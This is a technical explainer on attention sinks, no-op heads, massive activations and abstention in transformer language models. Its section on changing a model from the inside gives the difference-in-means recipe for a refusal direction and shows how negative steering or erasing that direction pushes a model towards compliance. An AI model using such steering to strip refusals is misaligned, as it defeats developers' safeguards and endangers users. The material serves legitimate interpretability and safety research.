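# How language models implement doing nothing, and why it matters for steering

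## Two ways a language model can do nothing

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Chat assistants work the same way, but they have been trained further so that the continuation is a useful reply.

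A language model can do nothing in two senses. First, one of its components can run and leave the computation almost unchanged. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a trained network compute, call this a no-op, a programming term for an instruction that has no effect. Second, the whole model can decline to answer because it lacks the knowledge, the question is unclear, or the request breaks a safety rule.

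### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformers in Meta's Llama family. Their details differ from those of other models, but the description fits most open models closely enough because Llama strongly influenced later families such as Qwen and Mistral.

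The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there until some later layer cancels it. Every layer has two blocks, an attention block and then a feed-forward block, and each updates the stream in the same way:

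$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is one token's vector before block $i$, and $F_i$ is the function the block computes. An attention block also reads the vectors of other tokens, which the formula leaves out. A block does nothing when $F_i$ returns a vector close to zero.

RMSNorm is a rescaling step that each block applies to its input. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper form of an older method, from which they dropped the step that recentres the numbers. Leaving out a learned scale factor, the formula is

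$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries and $\lVert h \rVert$ is the vector's length. Multiply $h$ by ten and the output stays the same, so a block sees only the relative sizes of the entries. This has an odd consequence. With four entries, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) comes through unchanged, but (100, 1, 1, 1) comes out as roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). One huge entry all but wipes out the others in what the block reads, although the stream itself still holds them at full size.

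The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The output can be near zero, because the block adds nothing when its inner units are off.

Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each contains many attention heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. For every token a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them short vectors. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token so far, including the current one. Those scores become weights, and the head returns the weighted sum of the values:

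$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ for token $i$, scaled by a constant. A last matrix maps $o_i$ back to the width of the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of tokens to read from is completely separable from what the head copies out of them. The queries and keys make up the query-key circuit, which settles the first, and the value and output matrices make up the output-value circuit, which settles the second.

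### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

The softmax function computes the attention weights. It makes every weight positive and makes the weights for each token sum to one. Because it depends only on the differences between scores, three tokens that all score −10 get a third of the attention each, just as they would if they all scored 0. Giving every token a low score therefore does not reduce the total attention.

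A head that links a closing bracket to its opening bracket, for example, has nothing to fetch in a sentence without brackets. It must still return some average of the values available to it, which goes into the stream. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this as the lack of a natural "null" option.

There are two ways round it. The values could happen to cancel, or the head could put nearly all its weight on one token whose value is close to zero. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a head which concentrates its attention has only the second way open to it. Suppose a head gives at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention to token $s$, and its output has length at most $\delta$. The other tokens together can contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, where $V_{\max}$ is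 the length of the longest value, so they can cancel only that much of what $s$ contributes. It follows that

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If a head puts 95% of its attention on one token and its output is no longer than 1% of the longest value vector, that token's value vector can be at most about 6% as long as the longest. The query-key circuit can concentrate attention on one token, but the head's output is close to zero only if the output-value circuit produces almost nothing from that token.

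Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head on a task that requires doing nothing on some inputs but not others. The inputs were random vectors. The correct output was zero for vectors that pointed to one side of a fixed direction and the input itself for the rest, so a head that was permanently off would fail. Across the runs they tested, training produced a token with a near-zero value, and the head attended to it whenever the correct output was zero. They call this an adaptive no-op because the same head is still active on other inputs.

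*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tests how much of this is due to softmax and how much to the task. In a one-layer model that had to act only at a trigger token, the head put almost all its attention on the first token at every other position. A model with ReLU in place of softmax did the task about as well, with almost no attention on the first token. ReLU turns negative scores into zeros, so all the weights can be zero at once. This is a toy model, but changes to softmax have a similar effect in larger models. One variant adds 1 to the softmax denominator, so that three scores of −10 yield a total weight of about 0.0001 instead of 1. Su and colleagues report that it cut the share of attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

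Researchers call a token that absorbs attention in this way an attention sink. Attention to a sink does not by itself establish a no-op. In image-processing transformers, Fesser and colleagues found some sinks whose value vectors were under a fifth of the usual length and others whose value vectors were of ordinary length. Heads attending to the second group added the same sizeable vector to many tokens. To show that a head is doing nothing, researchers have to measure what it adds, which an attention map doesn't show.

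### Withholding an answer

A model that replies "I don't know" still runs a pass through every layer for each token, so a forty-token refusal takes as many passes as a forty-token answer. The output step has its own version of the softmax rule, since the probabilities over the vocabulary must sum to one and some token always has to come next. A model could in principle emit its end-of-reply marker at once, but assistants write out a sentence because developers train them on such sentences. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes one method, in which developers replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and trained on the result.

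Abstention is any withholding of an answer, whatever the reason. Wen and colleagues trace the reasons to the query, to the model's knowledge and to human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, illustrate each with a pair of prompts that differ in one slot:

| Reason to abstain | Prompt that calls for abstention | Matched prompt that does not |
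|---|---|---|
| Unclear query | Release date of the film *Casino Royale* | Release date of the 2006 film *Casino Royale* |
| Missing knowledge | Author of *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel | Author of *Pride and Prejudice* |
| Human values | A tutorial on picking a front-door lock | A tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan |

A model refuses when it abstains because it was trained to treat the request as harmful or disallowed, as in the lock example. It may still be able to explain how to pick a lock.

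The literature uses these terms more loosely. Wen and colleagues define abstention as "the refusal to answer a query", which makes the two words synonyms. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reserves abstention for queries that a model cannot reliably resolve, which would exclude a harmful request with a clear answer. Wen and colleagues also allow for partial abstention, where a model says it can't answer and then offers a guess. Under the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, a reply that points out a flaw in the question counts as abstention, but one that answers the question as written without enough caveats or signs of doubt does not. Abstention rates from different papers may therefore not measure the same thing.

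A model's default is what it does when no internal signal makes it do otherwise. Consider a model that answers questions about famous people and declines questions about invented ones. It could decline by default and answer only when a signal marks the person as familiar, or answer by default and decline only when a signal marks the person as unfamiliar. Both designs produce the same behavior until the signal fails. The first model then declines questions about everyone, while the second confidently answers questions about people who don't exist.

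### Changing a model from the inside

Researchers tell such wirings apart by changing something inside the model while it runs and watching the output. Ablating a component means replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Patching an activation means replacing it with the one that the same component produced on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running "The Colosseum is in" with some activations taken from "The Louvre is in". If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, the patched activations carry information about the landmark.

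Ablation can make a useful head look like a no-op, because another head may take over its task once it is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these backup heads and cite a case where the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one recognisable concept. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times as large as the vector. It also warns that the rewriting is imperfect and that small errors can build up in later layers.

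Activation steering changes behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream during a run. In the notation of Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, the activation $h$ at a chosen layer becomes

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha s$$

where $s$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a vector for refusal, a positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards refusing and a negative one towards complying.

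The usual recipe for $s$ is difference-in-means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and token position each time, and subtract one average from the other:

$$s = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harm}}} h(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{q \in D_{\text{safe}}} h(q)$$

It needs little data. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 prompts of each sort to compute a candidate vector at every layer and at each position after the instruction. They kept the vector that worked best on another 32 prompts of each sort. Researchers call the direction of such a vector a refusal direction.

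But the subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets, and harmful and harmless prompts from different collections also differ in topic and phrasing. Itai and colleagues built their matched pairs to remove those differences. On the model Qwen3-4B, vectors from matched pairs changed abstention more than vectors from separately collected prompts did, which suggests that part of an ordinary difference-in-means vector is unrelated to abstention.

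Erasing a direction means subtracting from each activation its component along that direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a second formula, alongside steering: $x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot r)\,r$, where $r$ is a unit vector. Steering adds the same amount for every prompt, whereas the amount erasing removes depends on the prompt. The effect of steering also depends on RMSNorm, which passes only relative sizes to each block, so a given $\alpha s$ makes less difference at a token whose stream already has a very large norm.

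The two senses of doing nothing could be connected inside a model. Suppose certain heads carry evidence of harm from the user's request to the position where the reply begins. If those heads attend to a near-empty token instead, the evidence never arrives, and a model that answers by default will comply. A steering vector might make these idle heads active again, or it might not affect them. But refusal could also depend on parts of the network that idle heads don't affect, in which case the two senses would be largely unrelated. Do the two share any mechanisms, and does either make steering harder or safety weaker?

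## Attention sinks: attention parked on the first token

Researchers noticed idle heads before they had a name for them. In 2018 Google released BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole passage at once and fills in hidden words. Its input has a separator token after each piece of text. For *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT and recorded what its 144 heads attended to. In layers 6 to 10, the separator got more than half of the attention. It occurs twice in a passage of 128 tokens, so an even spread would have given it about 1/64.

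Clark and colleagues thought attention to the separator was more likely a no-op than a way for heads to read a summary of the passage collected there. If the separator collected a summary, heads at the separator should attend broadly over the passage, but more than 90% of their attention went to the separators themselves. One head links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb 87% of the time. At words that aren't nouns, it has no link to make and mostly attends to the separator. Clark and colleagues also measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, small changes in attention to the separator made almost no difference.

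Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found the same behaviour while trying to store BERT's activations in 8 bits. A few enormous activations made this hard, and over 97% of them were at separators, full stops and commas. Attention heads connected with these activations put nearly all their attention on those tokens, whose value vectors were small, so the heads' output was close to zero. The paper attributes the enormous activations to softmax. It argues that softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so training keeps widening the gaps between scores to shrink the unwanted weights, which makes some activations keep growing.

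To test this they retrained BERT with a softmax that can reach zero:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

With $\gamma = -0.03$, every weight below about 0.029 becomes zero. BERT's passages had at most 128 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly over a full-length passage would give each token a weight of 1/128, which is below the cutoff, so the head could output nothing. The largest activation fell from about 735 to 20, and the model predicted text slightly better. With $\gamma = -0.003$, the cutoff is below 1/128, and the largest activation stayed near 690. This pattern is what one would expect if the extreme values exist to help heads do nothing.

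Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the name in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while working on very long chats. A program that runs a chat model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, and the obvious way to save space is to drop the oldest. They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity was 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

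Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, they found that the 4,096th token of a text often gave more than half of its attention to the first token, in every layer but the lowest two. They suggest that the first token gets this role because Llama processes text from left to right, so every later token can attend to it.

Definitions and thresholds still differ. Su and colleagues call a token a sink only if it gets a great deal of attention and also carries little information. Fesser and colleagues require only the attention, which leaves open what the sink contributes. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average, and 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B qualify. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs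 attend to the first token?*, use a threshold of 80% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, and 46% of its heads qualify.

### How a sink cancels a head's output

To keep heads idle, a sink needs a key that matches most queries and a value close to zero.

Suppose a head reads from 100 tokens and gives them all the same score. Each gets 1% of the attention, and the output is the average of all 100 values. Now raise the first token's score by 8. Its weight becomes

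$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+99} \approx \frac{2981}{3080} \approx 0.97$$

and the other 99 tokens share the remaining 3%. If the first token's value is zero, the output shrinks to about 3% of its former length. If its value were of ordinary size, the head would instead add nearly all of that value to the residual stream, at every token where this happened.

The head can still fetch information from other tokens. If one of them scores 12, it gets 98% of the attention and the output is close to that token's value. The sink's score works as a threshold that other tokens' scores have to exceed.

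The same arithmetic explains the perplexity of 5,158. Once the sink is deleted, the other 99 tokens' weights must sum to one, so each rises about 31-fold. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds an average of those 99 tokens' values, so removing a token that contributes nothing can ruin a model's predictions. The arithmetic also reconciles this result with the one from BERT, where small changes in attention to the separator hardly mattered.

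In a longer text, the first token needs a larger lead to keep the same share of attention. With 10,000 tokens, a lead of 8 gives it only 23%, and the lead must rise to about 12.6 to bring its share back to 97%.

The high score comes from the direction of the sink's key. A score is a dot product, which depends on two lengths and an angle:

$$q \cdot k = \lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k \rVert \cos\theta$$

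Gu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, the first token's key is much shorter than the other keys, which on its own would lower its score. But the small angle between this key and other tokens' queries more than makes up for its length. For example, a key a third as long as the rest still scores twice as high if its cosine is 0.6 and theirs is 0.1. The first token's value is also much shorter than the other values.

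*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how one key can line up with so many different queries in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-2 adds a fixed learned vector, called a bias, to every query, so a key that lines up with the bias gets the same boost to its attention score from every token. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position in the text, and the first feed-forward block turns the vector for position one into a vector whose key lines up with the bias.

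They tested each step by disrupting it. Tokens in the second half of a text normally gave the first position 56% of their attention. Removing the query bias cut this to 25%, and giving the first position its neighbour's position vector cut it to 2%. Erasing the first token's meaning while keeping its position left the figure at 56%. Many other models have no query bias or no position vectors of this kind but still have sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce the same behaviour through different circuits. In Llama-style models, the first token gets its unusual key from a few extreme values in its residual stream, which the next section covers.

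### When sinks form

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding word embeddings, on 5 billion tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run and then grew. They were weaker at low learning rates and did not appear with much less training data.

Sinks depend little on what the text says. In Llama-3-8B, 91% of heads had a sink even when the input was a string of random tokens. No head had one when the input was a single token repeated many times. Identical tokens at the start of a text have identical vectors in this model, so none stands out and they share the attention. Further training as a chat assistant also changed little, since 99.0% of heads had a sink before it and 98.9% had one after. Sinks are therefore already in place when developers start training a model to refuse requests.

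Training can move the sink to another token. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in second or third place in every training text, that token became the sink. But *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that when the fixed token was more than about 16 places from the start, the first token was the sink again.

Gu and colleagues' most telling experiment gave each head a sink from outside the text. They added one extra learned key to every head, belonging to no token, and fixed its value at zero. The extra key took over completely, and the model predicted text as well as before. They then repeated the training with longer fixed values:

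| Length of the extra key's value | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

As the extra value grew, the heads stopped using the extra key and sinks returned to the first token, whose value training can still shrink. The heads' use of the extra key when its value was fixed at zero suggests that they don't attend to a sink for information, since a zero value carries none. At least in small models, a sink can form wherever heads can put attention without adding anything to their output.

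Gu and colleagues also replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between zero and one independently of the other scores. Fewer than 1% of heads then had a sink. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one, the figure rose to 30%. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to plain sigmoid cut the share from 45% to 2.5% but made predictions slightly worse.

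### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads also help keep the vectors of different tokens from becoming too similar. Repeatedly averaging the tokens' values over many layers makes their vectors more and more alike, until the model can no longer distinguish them. In a stack of attention layers alone, the differences shrink exponentially with depth. The residual stream and the feed-forward blocks counteract this, but Barbero and colleagues think large models still need a way to limit mixing, and that sinks provide it.

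They measure mixing by how much one token's final vector changes after a small change to another token's input, and they prove an upper bound on it:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention between two tokens summed over a layer's heads, with an extra term for the residual stream when the two are the same token. A change to token $i$ reaches token $j$ along many paths, and the strength of a path is the product of the weights along it. Attention that goes to a sink is taken from the links between other tokens, which weakens every path through those links. The derivation treats the attention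 weights as fixed, although changing a token would alter them. A high upper bound also does not show that mixing is high, so the argument depends on the experiments.

In Google's Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they left out the special token that marks the start of a text. Some of the extra spread may come from general damage to the model's processing, if Gemma depends on its start token the way one of their own small models did. That model always had the start token in first place during training, and leaving it out raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

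The training experiments avoid that problem. Models with about 120 million parameters had almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens and many more when trained on longer texts, though all of them saw the same amount of text and predicted it about equally well. Sinks are also more common in larger models. At the 80% threshold, 46% of heads had a sink in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

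Both trends fit the over-mixing account. The size trend would also appear if larger models had more specialised heads, since more of them would be idle on any given text. The over-mixing and no-op accounts are compatible, because an idle head mixes nothing. Over-mixing is a reason why many idle heads could be useful, and the no-op account describes how each of them stays idle.

Barbero and colleagues also describe a head in Gemma's first layer that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. In their example, the start token has the shortest value vector the head can read, and the apostrophe has the longest.

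### A proof that some tasks require a sink

Heads of this kind inspired the trigger task in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*. The input is a start token followed by tokens with random content, one of which is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the head must output the average of the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. The paper proves that any one-layer softmax model that does this task with a small enough error must give nearly all its attention to the start token at every later position except the trigger. This holds however the model was trained.

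The core of the argument fits in three positions:

1. At the first position the head can read only the start token, and it must output zero. The start token's value is therefore close to zero.
2. Suppose the second token is an ordinary one. The head must output zero here too. The start token adds almost nothing, so nothing can cancel the second token's contribution. If the head gives the second token a real share of its attention, that token's value must also be close to zero.
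3. Now put the trigger in third place. The correct output is the average of the second and third tokens, so it depends on the second token's content. But if that token's value is close to zero, its content cannot get through. It can only change how much of the trigger's own value comes out, and this moves the output along a single line, while the correct answers vary in other directions too.

The model would then fail at the trigger, so it can't have given the second token a significant share of its attention in step 2. That attention must have gone to the start token. The full proof extends this to longer texts using only two properties of softmax: the weights never all vanish, and adding a token never raises the weight of an existing one. The theorem doesn't apply to designs that let a head scale its own output towards zero, which a later section covers.

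The result is much weaker for models with several layers, guaranteeing only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions other than the trigger. Real language models also do far more than this task. Still, the theorem shows that sinks are not always an accident that better training would remove, because a single softmax head needs a sink to output nothing at most positions and the correct result at one.

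### Whether sinks are inert

The proof concerns heads that must output nothing, so it doesn't show that every sink in a trained model serves this purpose. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two interpretations in the literature. In one, the sink is a null position for heads with nothing to retrieve. In the other, it is a place where the model stores information for later use.

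The staging-area reading best fits image models, where every patch can attend to every other and a sink can gather information from all of them. Fesser and colleagues allow for both readings. Besides the single head that learned a no-op, they trained a two-layer transformer to add a transformed copy of one chosen token to every position. This model also learned a sink, but the sink's value vector was as long as any other token's. They call this a broadcast sink.

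They then intervened on both kinds of sink in pretrained image models. For sinks with near-zero values, setting the value to exactly zero changed the model's output little, while giving the sink an ordinary value or blocking attention to it changed the output much more. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero did substantial damage. Swapping in the sink value from a different image did much less damage than inserting an ordinary value, so most of what these sinks broadcast is the same for every image.

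Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, argue that sinks aren't inert in models that take in video, sound and text. They removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni. Removing a head that gave 76% of its attention to sinks raised the scores on two tests by a combined 1.4%, while removing another that gave sinks 78% lowered them by 3.9%. They take this as evidence that the sink's value does more than absorb attention. The result does show that a head can attend heavily to a sink and still be useful. But a head like the apostrophe head is useful at the few tokens where it isn't idle, so removing it would do harm even if the sink's value were zero.

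Yoo and colleagues also set the largest entry of the sink's key to zero, which drove attention away from the sink. Accuracy on one benchmark fell from 54.1% to 48.6%, and in a second model from 51.7% to 37.8%. The same drop would occur if the sink were a no-op, because idle heads would have to read from ordinary tokens instead. In a more direct test, they rotated the outputs of heads at other tokens towards the sink's value, which raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Letting the sinks gather information from later tokens raised it by at most 0.25 points. If the sink's value is useful in these models, the measured benefit of adding to it is small.

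Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary* that in language models that read from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector contains nothing about the text that follows. They lifted this restriction at a single layer, letting the first token attend to the whole prompt once before the model began to answer. Average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points in the four models they tested, about the size of the reported standard deviations. Attention to the first token also became less dominant. With this change, the first token can evidently carry information about the prompt.

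This argument covers the sink at the start of a chat, where the first token is usually the same special marker. The value a head reads from that marker is identical for a harmful request and a harmless one, though the head may still add a constant vector that the model relies on. Only the amount of attention the marker gets can depend on the request, through the queries of later tokens and the other keys that compete with it. The argument doesn't cover sinks that form on later full stops and line breaks, because those tokens can attend to the text before them.

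## Massive activations: how the sink token is made

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the extreme values that give a sink token its unusual key in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In Llama 2 7B, the residual stream has 4,096 entries, or channels, for each token. In the middle layers, a typical channel holds a value of about 0.2 in magnitude. Channels 1415 and 2533 hold values in the hundreds or thousands, up to about 2,600, but only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In some models, the largest values are 100,000 times the typical magnitude.

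"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" defines a massive activation as a value that exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median or more. These activations occur in fixed channels, and both the channels and the tokens vary by model. Llama 2 13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral 8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of".

The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. The largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the run continue. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. Setting each massive activation to its average value left perplexity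 at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. The model breaks without large values in those places, but it doesn't use their variation from text to text, and in this respect they resemble a learned bias.

### Step-up and step-down blocks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced where the values come from. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, adds the massive activations to the stream in a single step. Block 62 cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. They call these step-up and step-down blocks. The blocks in between typically change the same channels by a hundredth to a thousandth as much, so the values persist until block 62. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 adds the massive activations, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

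Two other groups also traced the values to a single early layer. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that these values appear at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. RMSNorm's learned scale factors first enlarge the first token's vector more than the others, and the feed-forward block then does most of the amplifying.

Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, tested how much Llama 3.1 405B depends on the weights responsible for massive activations. In the feed-forward block of one early layer, they zeroed the input weights of the five inner units, out of thousands, that respond most strongly to the start token. These weights are about 0.00004% of the model's total, yet average accuracy fell from 81% to 38%. When they instead kept those five units and zeroed the input weights of all the others in the block, accuracy fell only to 76%, so the five units account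 for most of the block's contribution to accuracy.

### Why the feed-forward block acts as an amplifier

The feed-forward blocks in Llama have three weight matrices instead of the usual two:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector after RMSNorm, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If SiLU changes its inputs little for a token, each inner unit is roughly the product of two weighted sums of $x$, so doubling $x$ would roughly quadruple the output.

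Each output channel $k$ can therefore be written as a quadratic form, $x^\top S_k x$, where $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix computed from the block's weights. For most channels $S_k$ has no dominant direction. For the channels with massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that a single eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is far larger than the rest, so only the part of $x$ along the matching unit eigenvector $s$ matters:

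$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

The last step holds because RMSNorm gives $x$ the length $\sqrt{d}$, and $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$. For a vector in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. For a vector exactly along $s$, the output is $d\lambda_k$, which is 4,096 times as large in Llama 2 7B. The block therefore amplifies tokens that line up with $s$ and barely changes the rest.

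All the affected channels share nearly the same $s$. They therefore rise together, in ratios fixed by their eigenvalues.

The first token lines up with $s$ because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of one, and the attention block reduces to a linear map of the token's own vector that is the same in every prompt. Training has shaped this map to turn almost any token towards $s$. In seven Llama and Qwen models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by putting each vocabulary item in first position. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced massive activations there, but they rarely did at later positions. Most of the items that didn't produce them in first position were rare characters whose vectors had barely changed in training.

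Full stops and line breaks become sink tokens in a similar way. In the early layers, many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, much like the first token, which can attend only to itself. A prompt that repeats one token many times has a similar effect, because each copy can attend only to identical tokens. A later section describes the failures that result.

### A single input channel as the switch

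*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) disputes one step of this derivation, the assumption that SiLU leaves its input roughly unchanged. The paper compares SiLU's inputs and outputs at the first token in six models. If SiLU changed nothing, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of 1 and equal lengths. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity was 0.97 and the output was 81% as long as the input, which roughly fits the assumption. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 0.23 and 16%.

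Their alternative starts from the vector that enters the step-up block at the first token. In Llama 3.2 1B, channel 894 of that vector had a value of about 8.8, and every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. When a single channel has a large value $c$, the inner units with a positive gate weight for that channel grow in proportion to $c^2$, while SiLU shuts off those with a negative gate weight. For channel 894, one inner unit dominates almost completely, and its output weights are large only in the channels that end up with massive activations. The squared growth therefore holds even where SiLU has a large effect. Both papers describe a quadratic amplifier, but they differ on which inner units take part.

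To test the switch, Mao and colleagues fed the block random numbers that included a few large values. Moving the largest value into channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into channel 0 or 1742 did not. They found such a channel in all six models, at a different position in each. In three of the models, the channel's value had to be strongly negative instead of positive.

They also overwrote channel 894 at the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured attention in the next layer. The first token normally received 89% of the attention, and this share held at every value down to −2.5, including zero. By −7.5 it had dropped to about 46%, and at strongly negative values the massive activations were gone. Some of that 46% is automatic, because the first token can attend only to itself. In a ten-token sentence with evenly spread attention, the first token would still receive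 29%.

The channel can therefore turn the effect off, but only at values far from its usual ones. Zeroing the channel left the sink intact, so it may be too strong to say that this one channel "controls" the effect. The result suggests that either other channels help trigger the massive activations or the sink survives with much smaller ones.

### How normalisation makes a fixed address

RMSNorm shrinks the massive activations before any attention head receives them. Suppose a token has values of 2,557 and −1,507 in its two massive channels and about 0.2 in a typical other channel. Its length is about 2,970, nearly all of it from the two large entries. Apart from its learned scale factors, RMSNorm multiplies the vector by 64, the square root of 4,096, and divides by this length. The two large entries become about 55 and −32, and the typical entry becomes 0.004, compared with a size of around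 1 for entries in an ordinary token.

Only the ratio between the two massive activations matters, so halving both would give almost the same result. That ratio is also nearly fixed. The four largest values that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for one Llama 2 7B example are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The ratio is about 1.7 for both the first two values and the last two, as it would be if each pair belonged to a different token and both tokens had the same pattern at different sizes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared such tokens directly and found that their vectors point in different directions before the step-up block but have a cosine similarity close to 1 after it.

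A head computes the sink token's key by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix. When only two entries are large, only two rows of the matrix contribute much, so the key is nearly the same in every prompt. Training can adjust those two rows in each head until the key is close to most queries, and can adjust the matching rows of the value matrix to keep the value small. Any head can then send its attention to the sink in any prompt. In heads without a sink, the queries are no closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens.

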